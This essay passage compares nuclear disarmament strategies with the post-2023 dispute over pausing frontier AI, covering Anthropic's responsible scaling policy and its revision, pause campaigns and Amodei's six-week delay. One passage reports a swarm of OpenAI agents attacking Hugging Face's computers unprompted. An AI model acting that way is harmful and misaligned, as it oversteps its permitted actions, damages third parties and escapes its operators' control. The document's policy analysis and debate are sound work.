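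The United States and its allies favour the step-by-step approach, disarmament through a series of partial measures in which the nuclear-armed states take part. The usual next steps are a ban on all nuclear tests, a halt to making plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons, and further cuts in warheads. These measures would bind the governments that have warheads, but they also need those governments' consent. The test ban treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. Nine are missing, including the United States, China, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Talks on bomb material are assigned to a conference in Geneva where every member has a veto. Pakistan has blocked them since 2009 because a halt would leave it permanently with less material than India.

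Under the prohibition-first approach, countries outlaw the weapons before the states that own them agree, in order to stigmatise the weapons and build pressure. Campaigners took the idea from the treaties against landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). The United States, Russia and China joined neither, yet in 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, stopped making them, citing weak orders and the political climate. Supporters of a nuclear ban hoped that banks would likewise stop lending to warhead and missile makers, and that parliaments in allied countries would refuse to host American bombs. The legitimation argument holds that regulating a weapon makes it respectable, and supporters of a ban reasoned conversely that outlawing it should make it disreputable.

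The comparison with the landmine treaty makes the nuclear ban look more promising than it is. Many countries that joined the landmine treaty owned landmines, and they destroyed tens of millions of them. Armies could also manage without mines, whereas governments with nuclear weapons tend to think their survival depends on those weapons. Even the older stigmas against landmines and cluster munitions have weakened when countries felt threatened. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

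### From a sentence to a treaty

UNODA's *Treaty overview*, a history by the UN's disarmament office, traces the ban to the 2010 conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members, who meet roughly every five years to review the treaty. The conference's final document, which the nuclear powers accepted, expressed deep concern at the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of nuclear weapons.

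The humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons were a useful subject for campaigners because nobody disputed them. Schelling had admitted in 1960 that the public would struggle to follow arguments about stability. Burns, fallout and overwhelmed hospitals are easier to understand, and doctors and Red Cross officials know more about them than missile experts do. In 2013 and 2014, Norway, Mexico and Austria held three conferences on the effects of nuclear explosions, known as the humanitarian initiative. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), a large majority of the world's states attended, along with hundreds of campaigners. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition that began in Australia in 2007, coordinated most of the campaigners. At the last conference, in Vienna, Austria pledged to help fill a "legal gap", because treaties banned biological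 and chemical weapons but not nuclear ones. More than 120 governments eventually joined the pledge.

The next review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in 2015, ended without a final document because the United States would not accept a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. The dispute had little to do with a nuclear ban, but it helped those who said that nothing would happen while a single government could block it. In December 2016 they took the proposed ban to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, and the Assembly called negotiations for 2017.

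Under the new rules the objectors could only stay away, and all nine nuclear-armed states and nearly all of America's allies did. The Netherlands attended because its parliament insisted, and on 7 July 2017 it cast the only vote against the treaty. Singapore abstained, and 122 states voted in favour. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize that year, and the treaty took effect in January 2021. Its drafters had produced a strong text in a few weeks of talks, largely because they did not need the agreement of the states it would disarm.

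### What the treaty forbids and how an owner could join

Members of the *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, test, make, own, transfer or use nuclear weapons. They also promise not to threaten to use them, which rules out nuclear deterrence, and not to let anyone station them on their territory. They may not help or encourage anyone else to do these things. The text does not mention alliances, and the Philippines is a member despite having a defence treaty with the United States. But a NATO country that helps to plan for nuclear war would have to stop doing so if it joined.

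A nuclear-armed state can join the treaty in two ways, which the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* calls "join and destroy" and "destroy and join". If Britain joined first, it would have to take its missile submarine off patrol at once and, within 60 days, submit a plan for destroying its warheads. It would negotiate the plan with an international authority, and the other members would have to approve it. According to ICAN, the destruction could take up to ten years. Joining first would amount to unilateral disarmament on the first day, since no other country would have to take its weapons out of service.

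The second way suits countries that want to disarm together. They could agree on their own timetable, destroy their weapons and then join the ban, after which the authority would check that nothing was left. South Africa similarly destroyed its weapons before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the nuclear-armed states would have to do the difficult work of negotiating disarmament themselves, which would look much like the step-by-step approach.

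### Objections and replies

The most common objection to the ban treaty is that no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The United States, Britain and France announced on the day of the vote that they never intended to. Supporters answer that they designed the treaty to put pressure on such governments from outside, so their refusal is weak evidence against it. They can add that the step-by-step approach has not produced a new limit on any country's arsenal since New START, which has now expired. Both points are fair, though the lack of new limits shows only that the step-by-step approach has failed too.

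Critics also say that the treaty is too thin on verification. It does not name the authority that would check a country's disarmament or say what inspectors could look at. Members that never had the bomb must accept at least the standard inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency, roughly the kind that Iraq evaded before 1991. The agency wrote stronger rules in response to Iraq, but the treaty requires only members that have already accepted those rules to keep them. A former nuclear power must meet a stricter standard, with an inspection agreement that gives credible assurance that no undeclared material remains. But that agreement may come into force as late as eighteen months after the last warhead has gone, which is a long delay if twenty hidden warheads could decide a war in a disarmed world.

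The members have begun to work on the missing authority through a working group first chaired by New Zealand and Mexico, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to eliminate nuclear weapons*. Supporters also argue that it would be pointless to settle inspection rules in detail before a country with warheads is ready to discuss them, since only the owners know how their weapons are built and stored. This is a reasonable defence of the drafting, though it doesn't solve the problem of hidden warheads, which no other treaty has solved either.

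The third complaint is that the pressure falls mainly on democracies. Campaigners can lobby the Dutch parliament or a Norwegian pension fund but have little influence over Russia, China or North Korea, so a successful campaign might weaken only one side's deterrent. John Major said much the same about CND in 1981. When the treaty's members first met, in June 2022, Russia had been making nuclear threats over Ukraine for four months. The members' declaration condemned all nuclear threats but did not name Russia.

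ICAN's best reply is that the treaty's members include many countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America whose goodwill Russia and China want. In November 2022 the leaders of the G20, which includes Russia and China, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Nobody knows how much the ban contributed to this, because India and China had their own reasons to discourage a nuclear war in Europe. But the theory predicts this kind of effect, and the declaration applied to non-democracies as well as democracies.

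In explaining its vote, the Dutch government cited not only NATO and weak verification but also a concern that the ban might undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty by competing with it. So far that fear looks exaggerated. The ban's preamble calls the older treaty the cornerstone of disarmament, and no country has left the older treaty for the ban.

### Waiting for better conditions

The American government had a more fundamental objection, which applied to its own step-by-step approach almost as much as to the ban. In 2018 Christopher Ford, by then an assistant secretary of state, argued that countries keep nuclear weapons because they feel threatened. So, he said, governments should work out what makes them insecure and try to change it before demanding cuts. He could point to the preamble of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which describes easing tension and strengthening trust as ways to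 make disarmament easier. From 2019 the State Department brought together several dozen countries, some of them supporters of the ban, to discuss how to create such conditions.

Hedley Bull would have agreed with most of this, and the record offers some support. The fastest cuts in history came in 1991, as the Cold War was ending, while the protests of 1983 had produced nothing similar. But weapons can also cause tension. The Soviet medium-range missiles of the late 1970s frightened West Europeans who had been getting on fairly well with Moscow, and the treaty that removed them helped make the later friendship possible. The nuclear powers also kept thousands of warheads through the 1990s, when relations were about as good as they have ever been.

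The other problem with Ford's condition is that nobody defined it. The American bishops had accepted deterrence on conditions they could not enforce against the government. Here the government set its own condition and would judge when it had been met, and a government that wants to keep its weapons can always conclude that the world is still too dangerous.

### What stigma has done so far

Because the ban works through pressure, its supporters have looked for evidence of that pressure in public opinion, finance and the policies of allied governments.

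Most Americans like the idea of the treaty until somebody criticises it. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, put arguments against it to a national sample of 1,219 people. One group read none, and each of the others read a different message. Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reran the analysis and got the same results:

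| What people read | Change in support for joining |
|---|---|
| The treaty is weakly enforced and verified | −19.1 points |
| The country needs its weapons as protection from other nuclear powers | −17.0 points |
| A cue about other people's opposition | −10.4 points |
| The treaty undermines the Non-Proliferation Treaty | −8.4 points |

Among people who read no criticism, 72 percent of women and 58 percent of men supported joining the treaty, or about 65 percent overall if the sexes were equally represented. Either of the two strongest messages would lower that overall figure to below half. Each figure could easily be off by several points, and the smallest effect is barely distinguishable from chance. Daarstad and colleagues found that the security argument lowered support by 28 points among women and only 8 among men, but the exact gap is even less reliable because each of those groups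 had roughly 120 people.

As with the freeze in 1982, support was broad but conditional. The experiment probably overstates how far support would fall in a real campaign, where people would also hear the other side's reply. The messages hardly changed what people thought of nuclear weapons themselves. Herzog and colleagues conclude that Americans may well support eventual elimination, but that majority support for immediate disarmament is far from certain.

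Dutch support for joining the ban treaty was higher when other countries would join too. In September 2020 the polling firm Kieskompas asked 1,603 Dutch adults about several ways of joining, and respondents could agree with more than one. Only 13 percent thought the Netherlands should never join. Joining whatever the country's allies did was supported by 48 percent, joining together with other European NATO members by 49 percent, and joining only when all the nuclear-armed states did by 59 percent. The most popular option would therefore require nothing of the Netherlands for the foreseeable future. Among people aged 30 or under, however, 59 percent supported joining whatever the allies did.

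The financial evidence is mixed. Six months after the 2017 vote, ABP, the pension fund for Dutch public employees, said it would sell its shares in makers of nuclear weapons. ICAN and the Dutch peace group PAX counted 338 financial institutions with large investments in such companies in a November 2021 report, and 260 in a report from early 2025. But the total amount invested did not shrink, and whenever one fund sells its shares, another investor has to buy them. Norway's state oil fund had begun excluding these companies more than a decade before the treaty. Since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, some European investors have relaxed their rules against investing in arms makers in general.

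Even a much larger boycott might have little effect. If it raised the interest rate on $50 billion of American nuclear contractors' debt by half a percentage point, they would pay an extra $250 million a year. The United States expects to spend about $95 billion a year on its nuclear forces, so if the contractors passed on the whole amount, that spending would rise by about a quarter of 1 percent. Textron gave up cluster bombs because customers had stopped ordering them, but the makers of nuclear missiles have only the government as a customer, and a pension fund's divestment will not embarrass it into cancelling its orders. Divestment is more useful for getting people to talk about the weapons than for making them unaffordable.

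### The allies move away

If stigma were working as its advocates hoped, its effects should appear first among America's non-nuclear allies, which are open to public pressure. None of the countries in NATO or East Asia that rely on American nuclear protection has joined the ban treaty, and several have moved in the other direction. Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017, declined to sign it in 2019 and joined NATO in 2024.

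Norway, which had hosted the first humanitarian conference, attended the members' meetings as an observer in 2022 and 2023. According to *Norway Skips UN Nuclear Ban Talks* (Teige, 2026), it stayed away in 2025, and campaigners saw no Norwegian delegation when the treaty's first review conference opened on 30 November 2026. Observers can speak but not vote, and Norway had said in 2023 that its presence was not a step towards signing. Espen Barth Eide, the foreign minister, told parliament that NATO had to keep a credible nuclear deterrent as long as Russia had nuclear weapons.

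Japan, the only country to have suffered a nuclear attack, refused to attend the treaty's review conference even as an observer. The foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, said that the treaty was inconsistent with Japan's policy of relying on American deterrence and that going would "send the wrong message" (Jiji Press, *Japan Not to Attend N-Arms Ban Treaty Review Conference*, 2026). The mayor of Hiroshima replied that the decision was clearly contrary to survivors' wishes. Akira Kawasaki (2026), a Japanese campaigner, writes that politicians with a new American cruise missile in mind are discussing whether to relax the country's long-standing rule against letting nuclear weapons in.

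Russia's war explains most of this better than any failing of the treaty, and a stigma may take decades to form. But if the norm weakens when people are frightened, it helps least when it is most needed. Persuading the allies would also do little to reduce the arsenals directly. The United States keeps roughly 100 bombs in Europe, about 2 percent of its warheads, and could bring them home without dismantling them.

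### Two conferences in 2026

Both approaches were tested in 2026, six months apart. The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York for four weeks in April and May. On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus on the eight-page final document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear plants.

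| Review conference | Result | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 2010 | Final document | Settled |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 2015 | None | A conference on the Middle East |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 2022 | None | Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 2026 | None | Iran |
| Ban treaty, 2026 | Declaration and nine decisions | How to pay for help to victims |

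Viet called a third failure in a row disastrous, and it may be, but consensus is hard to reach. If ten delegations each have a 10 percent chance of finding something they cannot accept, the conference has only about a 35 percent chance of agreeing. Disputes over steps towards disarmament were not the main cause of any of the three failures, and governments kept saying that they supported the treaty. The one success gives more reason for pessimism, because the nuclear powers did not carry out most of their part of the 64-action plan in the 2010 document.

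The ban treaty's members met in New York from 30 November to 4 December. The treaty had 75 full members, and another 26 countries had signed but not ratified it, according to a UN report carried in allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Together they make up just over half the world's countries, though only the 75 are fully bound. Growth has slowed a good deal, with the first 50 members joining in about three years and the next 25 in about six. All nine nuclear-armed states remain outside the treaty, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026).

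Agreement was easier among countries that had already renounced the weapons. In a joint declaration quoted in Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), they attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and called on all other countries to join. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they also agreed to set up an international mechanism to help people harmed by nuclear weapons and tests, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. The mechanism could be the treaty's most useful result for people who live near old test sites, and it doesn't depend on any nuclear power changing its position.

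Both wings of the movement spoke at the conference. Melissa Parke, who runs ICAN, said that there was "no such thing as the responsible management of a genocidal capability". Libby Flatoff of the Arms Control Association credited the treaty with strengthening the norms against nuclear threats and testing, but told its member states that it had not put enough pressure on the nuclear powers. In *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (Arms Control Association, 2026), she asked them to press the United States, Russia and China to freeze the size of their forces, keep extra warheads off existing missiles and return to serious talks. Parke might see these steps as an attempt at the responsible management she says is impossible. The treaty's members could support them all without giving up the ban, but they have no nuclear weapons of their own to limit.

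## Stopping frontier AI or scaling it responsibly: the dispute since 2023

The few companies that build frontier AI have the power to stop, unlike the countries behind the nuclear ban treaty. For the first years of the dispute, the companies also wrote almost all the American rules on how they built it. People who think the technology could cause a catastrophe have therefore disagreed since 2023 about whether to press the companies for better rules or tell them to stop.

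In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, asked all AI laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's models, and Elon Musk, who was setting up an AI company of his own. No laboratory paused. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for two decades, wanted an indefinite worldwide halt and refused to sign because he thought six months was far too little.

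### What the factions want

Stop AI, a small American group whose members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, is one of the few groups that literally want a permanent ban on superintelligence. It argues that nobody can prove in advance that a system smarter than its makers will stay under their control. But a permanent ban would give up whatever cures and discoveries superintelligence might bring, and it would get harder to enforce every year. If the computing power needed to build a dangerous system fell by about two-thirds a year, as some people in the 2023 debate assumed, after six years it would be about a thousandth of what it was. Inspectors who began by watching a few huge data centres would end up watching thousands of small ones.

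A larger group wants a pause until somebody shows that going further is safe. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants governments to agree to a pause by treaty. It is hard to decide how much proof is enough and who should judge it. Some people who share the campaigners' fears worry that a pause might never end. Past moratoriums have tended either to end quickly, like the voluntary one on recombinant DNA research in 1974, or to become law.

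Others want binding regulation like that for medicines, without a general halt. Companies would go on developing AI, but a regulator could refuse to let them train or release a particular model. If the test were so strict that every new model failed, the regulation would amount to a pause.

The remaining position is that companies should regulate themselves. They can do this without waiting for a legislature, and they know their models better than anyone else. But the company that writes the rules also judges whether it has kept them, and can change them.

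### From a threshold to a safeguard

ARC Evals, a testing organisation now called METR, developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one that September. Under such a policy, a company names an ability that would make a model dangerous, tests for it as its models improve, and decides beforehand what safeguards a model with that ability would need.

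A model reaches one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could significantly help somebody with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic must then screen conversations with classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that a thief could copy to obtain the whole model. If Anthropic could not put these protections in place in time, the original policy required it to hold the model back and stop training more powerful ones.

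Anthropic's original testing schedule had a safety margin. The company was to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in method, and at least every three months. The tests were supposed to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the effective compute at which a dangerous ability would appear. If the ability appears at 100 units, for example, the tests should give a warning from about 17. A model that passes at 16 units gets its next test by 64, so Anthropic would notice the problem before anyone trained a model at 100.

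This worked less neatly in practice. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the margin, and that no current technique could predict one with confidence. It had also finished a round of testing three days late. It judged the added risk minimal, extended the testing interval to six months, and replaced the fixed tests with a written case that a model was still far enough from each threshold.

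In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people make weapons, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. The policy worked roughly as intended. But Anthropic sets its own standards, so it can also relax them slightly before it has to meet them. Eight days before the release, it amended a footnote so that its security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing the model's weights.

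### "Pauses done right"

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's responsible scaling policy (RSP), defended it in October 2023 in *RSPs are pauses done right*. He welcomed the campaign for a pause because it built public support for regulation, but he thought the campaigners had no coherent policy. An RSP specified what would trigger a pause and what a company had to do before it could continue. He told critics that RSPs were a way to get a pause, not a substitute for one, though he did not think they were enough by themselves.

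Two weeks later, Holden Karnofsky's *We're Not Ready* (2023) took a position closer to the campaigners'. Karnofsky worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and had spent months helping to get companies to adopt responsible scaling policies. He wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause at once. His ideal pause would stop general improvements in AI beyond the best existing models, production of the hardware most useful for training them, and research into methods that would improve them. It would end when people knew how to go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and begin again before they went beyond that. He thought this could plausibly take decades. But he was less sure that a partial pause would help, and he saw responsible scaling policies as a good compromise with people who were less worried than he was.

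Both men disclosed a conflict of interest. Hubinger worked for Anthropic, and Karnofsky was married to its president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

Critics objected to calling these policies "responsible". Some of the people promoting them believed that AI had a 10 to 25 percent chance of killing everyone, and the critics argued that taking such a risk with other people's lives was not responsible in any ordinary sense. Other critics accused safety researchers of misleading the public by backing a policy that let progress towards human-level AI continue, when many privately thought that all of it should already have stopped. The legitimation argument about treaties was also applied to the companies' promises. Supporters described strict tests with fixed consequences, but the published policies were much vaguer, so a minister might conclude that the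 companies had the problem in hand.

One critic predicted that the competitive pressure that makes a company build models so fast would also discourage it from pausing. If it did pause until it believed its models were safe, he wrote, the same pressure would push it to resume as soon as possible.

Hubinger's point about triggers was good, and campaigners later became more precise about when a pause should end. But his argument depended on companies keeping their promise to stop even when stopping became expensive.

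### The 2025 statement and the two camps

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a short statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that companies could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. More than 100,000 people signed, including Bengio, his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former chief strategist, Steve Bannon. Unlike the 2023 letter, which would have stopped every model above a certain size for six months, the statement left companies free to build better tools for medicine or programming, but it set no end date for the ban on superintelligence.

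Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Institute, said that the statement usefully separated two camps in the AI safety movement. One wants to race to superintelligence safely, because its members think that somebody will build it anyway and that their own company or country should get there first. The other wants nobody to race. He added that the first camp tends to favour voluntary commitments and the second binding standards. Members of both camps, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had signed a one-sentence warning about extinction in May 2023. Tegmark offered the new statement to the chief executives of all the American frontier companies, and none signed.

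Many who replied to him disliked the division. An OpenAI researcher encouraged colleagues to sign if they wished but would not sign himself, because there was no agreed definition of superintelligence or of what it meant to work on it. He also expected a prohibition to drive development into secrecy. Another critic supported the condition about scientific consensus but not the one about public support, because people have often opposed things that turned out well. Others feared that sorting people into sides would make it harder for them to change their minds.

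The most substantial objection came from someone in neither camp, who wanted people to try hard for global coordination and to invest in safety in case coordination failed. He thought a relatively responsible company should not stop alone. Tegmark's supporters replied that such a company would still be choosing to keep building something that might kill everyone.

Tegmark answered the complaint about definitions by saying that legislators usually agree they want to ban something before experts work out the exact wording. That is reasonable for a petition, but his critics were right that a law would need the definition. His division works well on the question of whether to build superintelligence. The link he drew with regulation has held up less well, because a year later the head of Anthropic, who had declined to sign, was asking Congress to allow his own company's models to be blocked.

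### How Anthropic dropped its promise to stop

The 2023 policy had required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

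On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It added that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced its whole Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Williams and Freund of the research institute GovAI call this the policy's most significant update so far in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

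| | September 2023 | 2026 (versions 3.0 to 3.4) |
|---|---|---|
| What a dangerous ability leads to | Fixed safeguards for that level of danger | A plan for Anthropic, and a stricter recommendation for the whole industry |
| If the safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses training | Anthropic may pause, but promises to delay only in two situations |
| Schedule | Tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months | A public report on risks every three to six months |

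Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem. If one company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic therefore recommends strong measures for the whole industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

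The two remaining promises to delay concern what the policy calls highly capable models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it has a strong argument that it can prevent a catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the most likely situation, since Anthropic's chief executive says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

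The thresholds have also changed. In February the threshold for new biological weapons was a model that could significantly help a moderately well-funded team with expert support cause far more damage than Covid-19. By July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set the threshold at a model that could replace one of the few hundred specialists able to design such a weapon, but lowered the damage to a level comparable with Covid-19. The definition of doubled progress also became clearer. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, a doubled pace means two years' growth in one, or 81-fold. A company that doubled its researchers' productivity might still fall far short of that pace.

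Some of the changes made the policy stricter. Outsiders must now review certain reports on the most capable models, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, can request further reviews and approve the reviewers. In April Anthropic also made explicit that it could still pause whenever it thought it should.

The employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had been pushing for the change for about a year, and pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other companies did not make similar ones. But he accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that this was Anthropic's fault. A critic replied that if the promise had depended on competitors all along, the policy could have said so, and that employees had not described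 it to him that way. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some decided no company's safety commitments were worth anything.

The critics have the stronger argument here. Reserving the right to revise a promise is different from making a conditional promise, and people had taken jobs and supported policies in reliance on the stronger version. Anthropic's argument about collective action may still be correct, but if so, it was just as correct in 2023, when opponents of responsible scaling made it and supporters played it down. The commitment lasted two years and five months, and Anthropic never announced a halt under it.

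### Slowing down without stopping

In the summer of 2026, without being told to, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the attack and AI's growing ability to build its own successors in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that companies admit independent evaluators with roughly the access of an employee, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

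Amodei still thought that the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense. The models of that time could not deceive anybody or act for long by themselves, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he argued, researchers could learn much from the models, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is fair for laboratory research but weaker for government, because legislators could have used the extra time to set up a regulator whether or not the models were worth studying.

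According to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026), Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the essay, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it more cautiously, and the White House pushed back. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, David Karpf (2026), who writes about technology and politics, agreed with Amodei about the danger but not the remedy. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf answered that bank supervisors matter because the government can punish a bank. He also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale.

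Bengio had lost patience with the companies. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* on 23 September, he said that they admitted their products could cause a catastrophe yet offered no convincing technical solution. Two weeks later, Bengio (2026) published an open letter telling researchers who truly put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He argued that their work was not slowing the race enough because it sometimes conflicted with releasing the next model, and he did not expect governments to act in time. He conceded that insiders have far more information and resources than outsiders, but he offered them an alternative, as he was recruiting for LawZero, his own nonprofit laboratory.

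Whether leaving helps depends on how the companies respond. If they cannot replace their safety researchers, they may slow down, or they may carry on with worse safeguards. Joe Benton had found another option by the time Bengio wrote. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) explains that he was joining METR, the kind of independent evaluator that Amodei wanted to admit. There he could go on examining frontier models without depending on a frontier company for his salary.

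Bengio and Hinton also joined some 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 13 October 2026). Bengio evidently saw regulating the companies as compatible with getting their safety staff to leave.

### A six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. Anthropic wanted the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security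 incident had prompted the delay and that Amodei was ready to extend it. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated what such measures would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median figures:

| Measure | What it would put off | By how long |
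|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| The same 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, required by law | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| The same 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

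Delaying a training run by six weeks results in a net delay of only a few days because research continues in the meantime. A run that starts in January can use everything Anthropic's researchers learned in November and December, so the new model is better than it would have been, which makes up for most of the lost time. A waiting period, however, delays the research itself, and does so again with every new model. The figures for waiting periods assume that companies maintain the waiting periods throughout the period of rapid progress. Eli Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. All these figures are forecasts of a process that nobody has seen before.

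They also measure something Anthropic had not promised. If its engineers needed six weeks to secure the weights, the delay gave them six weeks, however soon dangerous capabilities arrive. The estimate is a stronger objection to presenting the delay as a slowdown in AI, as Amodei did when he called it very substantial in such a close race.

Some readers of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a discussion posted the same day, wondered whether the pause was real. They suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have used its computers for later stages of their training anyway. Others replied that a false announcement this public would tempt an employee to expose it. Outsiders cannot check, which is a good reason to give evaluators access to the company's records. Anthropic's policy did not require the delay, and nine months before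 announcing it, the company had dropped a promise that might have required one.

### Whether to stop alone

Amodei calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, wants the technology's benefits, and believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

One of the commenters on the six-week delay used a numerical example to argue against stopping alone. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80 percent if Anthropic builds the decisive system and 60 percent if anyone else does. If Anthropic has a one in three chance of building it first, staying in the race gives a 67 percent chance of a good outcome (a third of 80 plus two-thirds of 60), compared with 60 percent if it leaves. But Anthropic's presence may also make everyone hurry. If that lowers both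 figures by ten points, staying gives only 57 percent, and Anthropic should leave. The two choices are equal when the hurry lowers both figures by about seven points.

Nobody can measure that cost, and people's guesses about it follow their general opinion of the company fairly closely. Amodei believes Anthropic's example makes its rivals more careful, because they compete for the same employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that a company racing on both capability and safety makes its rivals race on both too. He thinks this is a poor trade because Anthropic's standard of safety is still woefully inadequate. By almost anyone's estimates, a slowdown that included all the leading companies would be better than either staying or leaving.

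Most of the middle positions call for a pause that is coordinated, conditional or both. A coordinated pause binds every leading developer at once, so that none falls behind by stopping. A conditional pause begins or ends when something specified happens, such as a model passing a dangerous threshold. Karnofsky's ideal pause in 2023 was both, and so is the one the AI Futures Project proposes. Under that proposal, the United States would first pause AI research on its own, as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it was serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. Like the Nuclear Freeze, the plan appeals both to people who want a permanent stop and to people who only want more time. It also specifies what happens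 if the other side refuses, which the Freeze did not.

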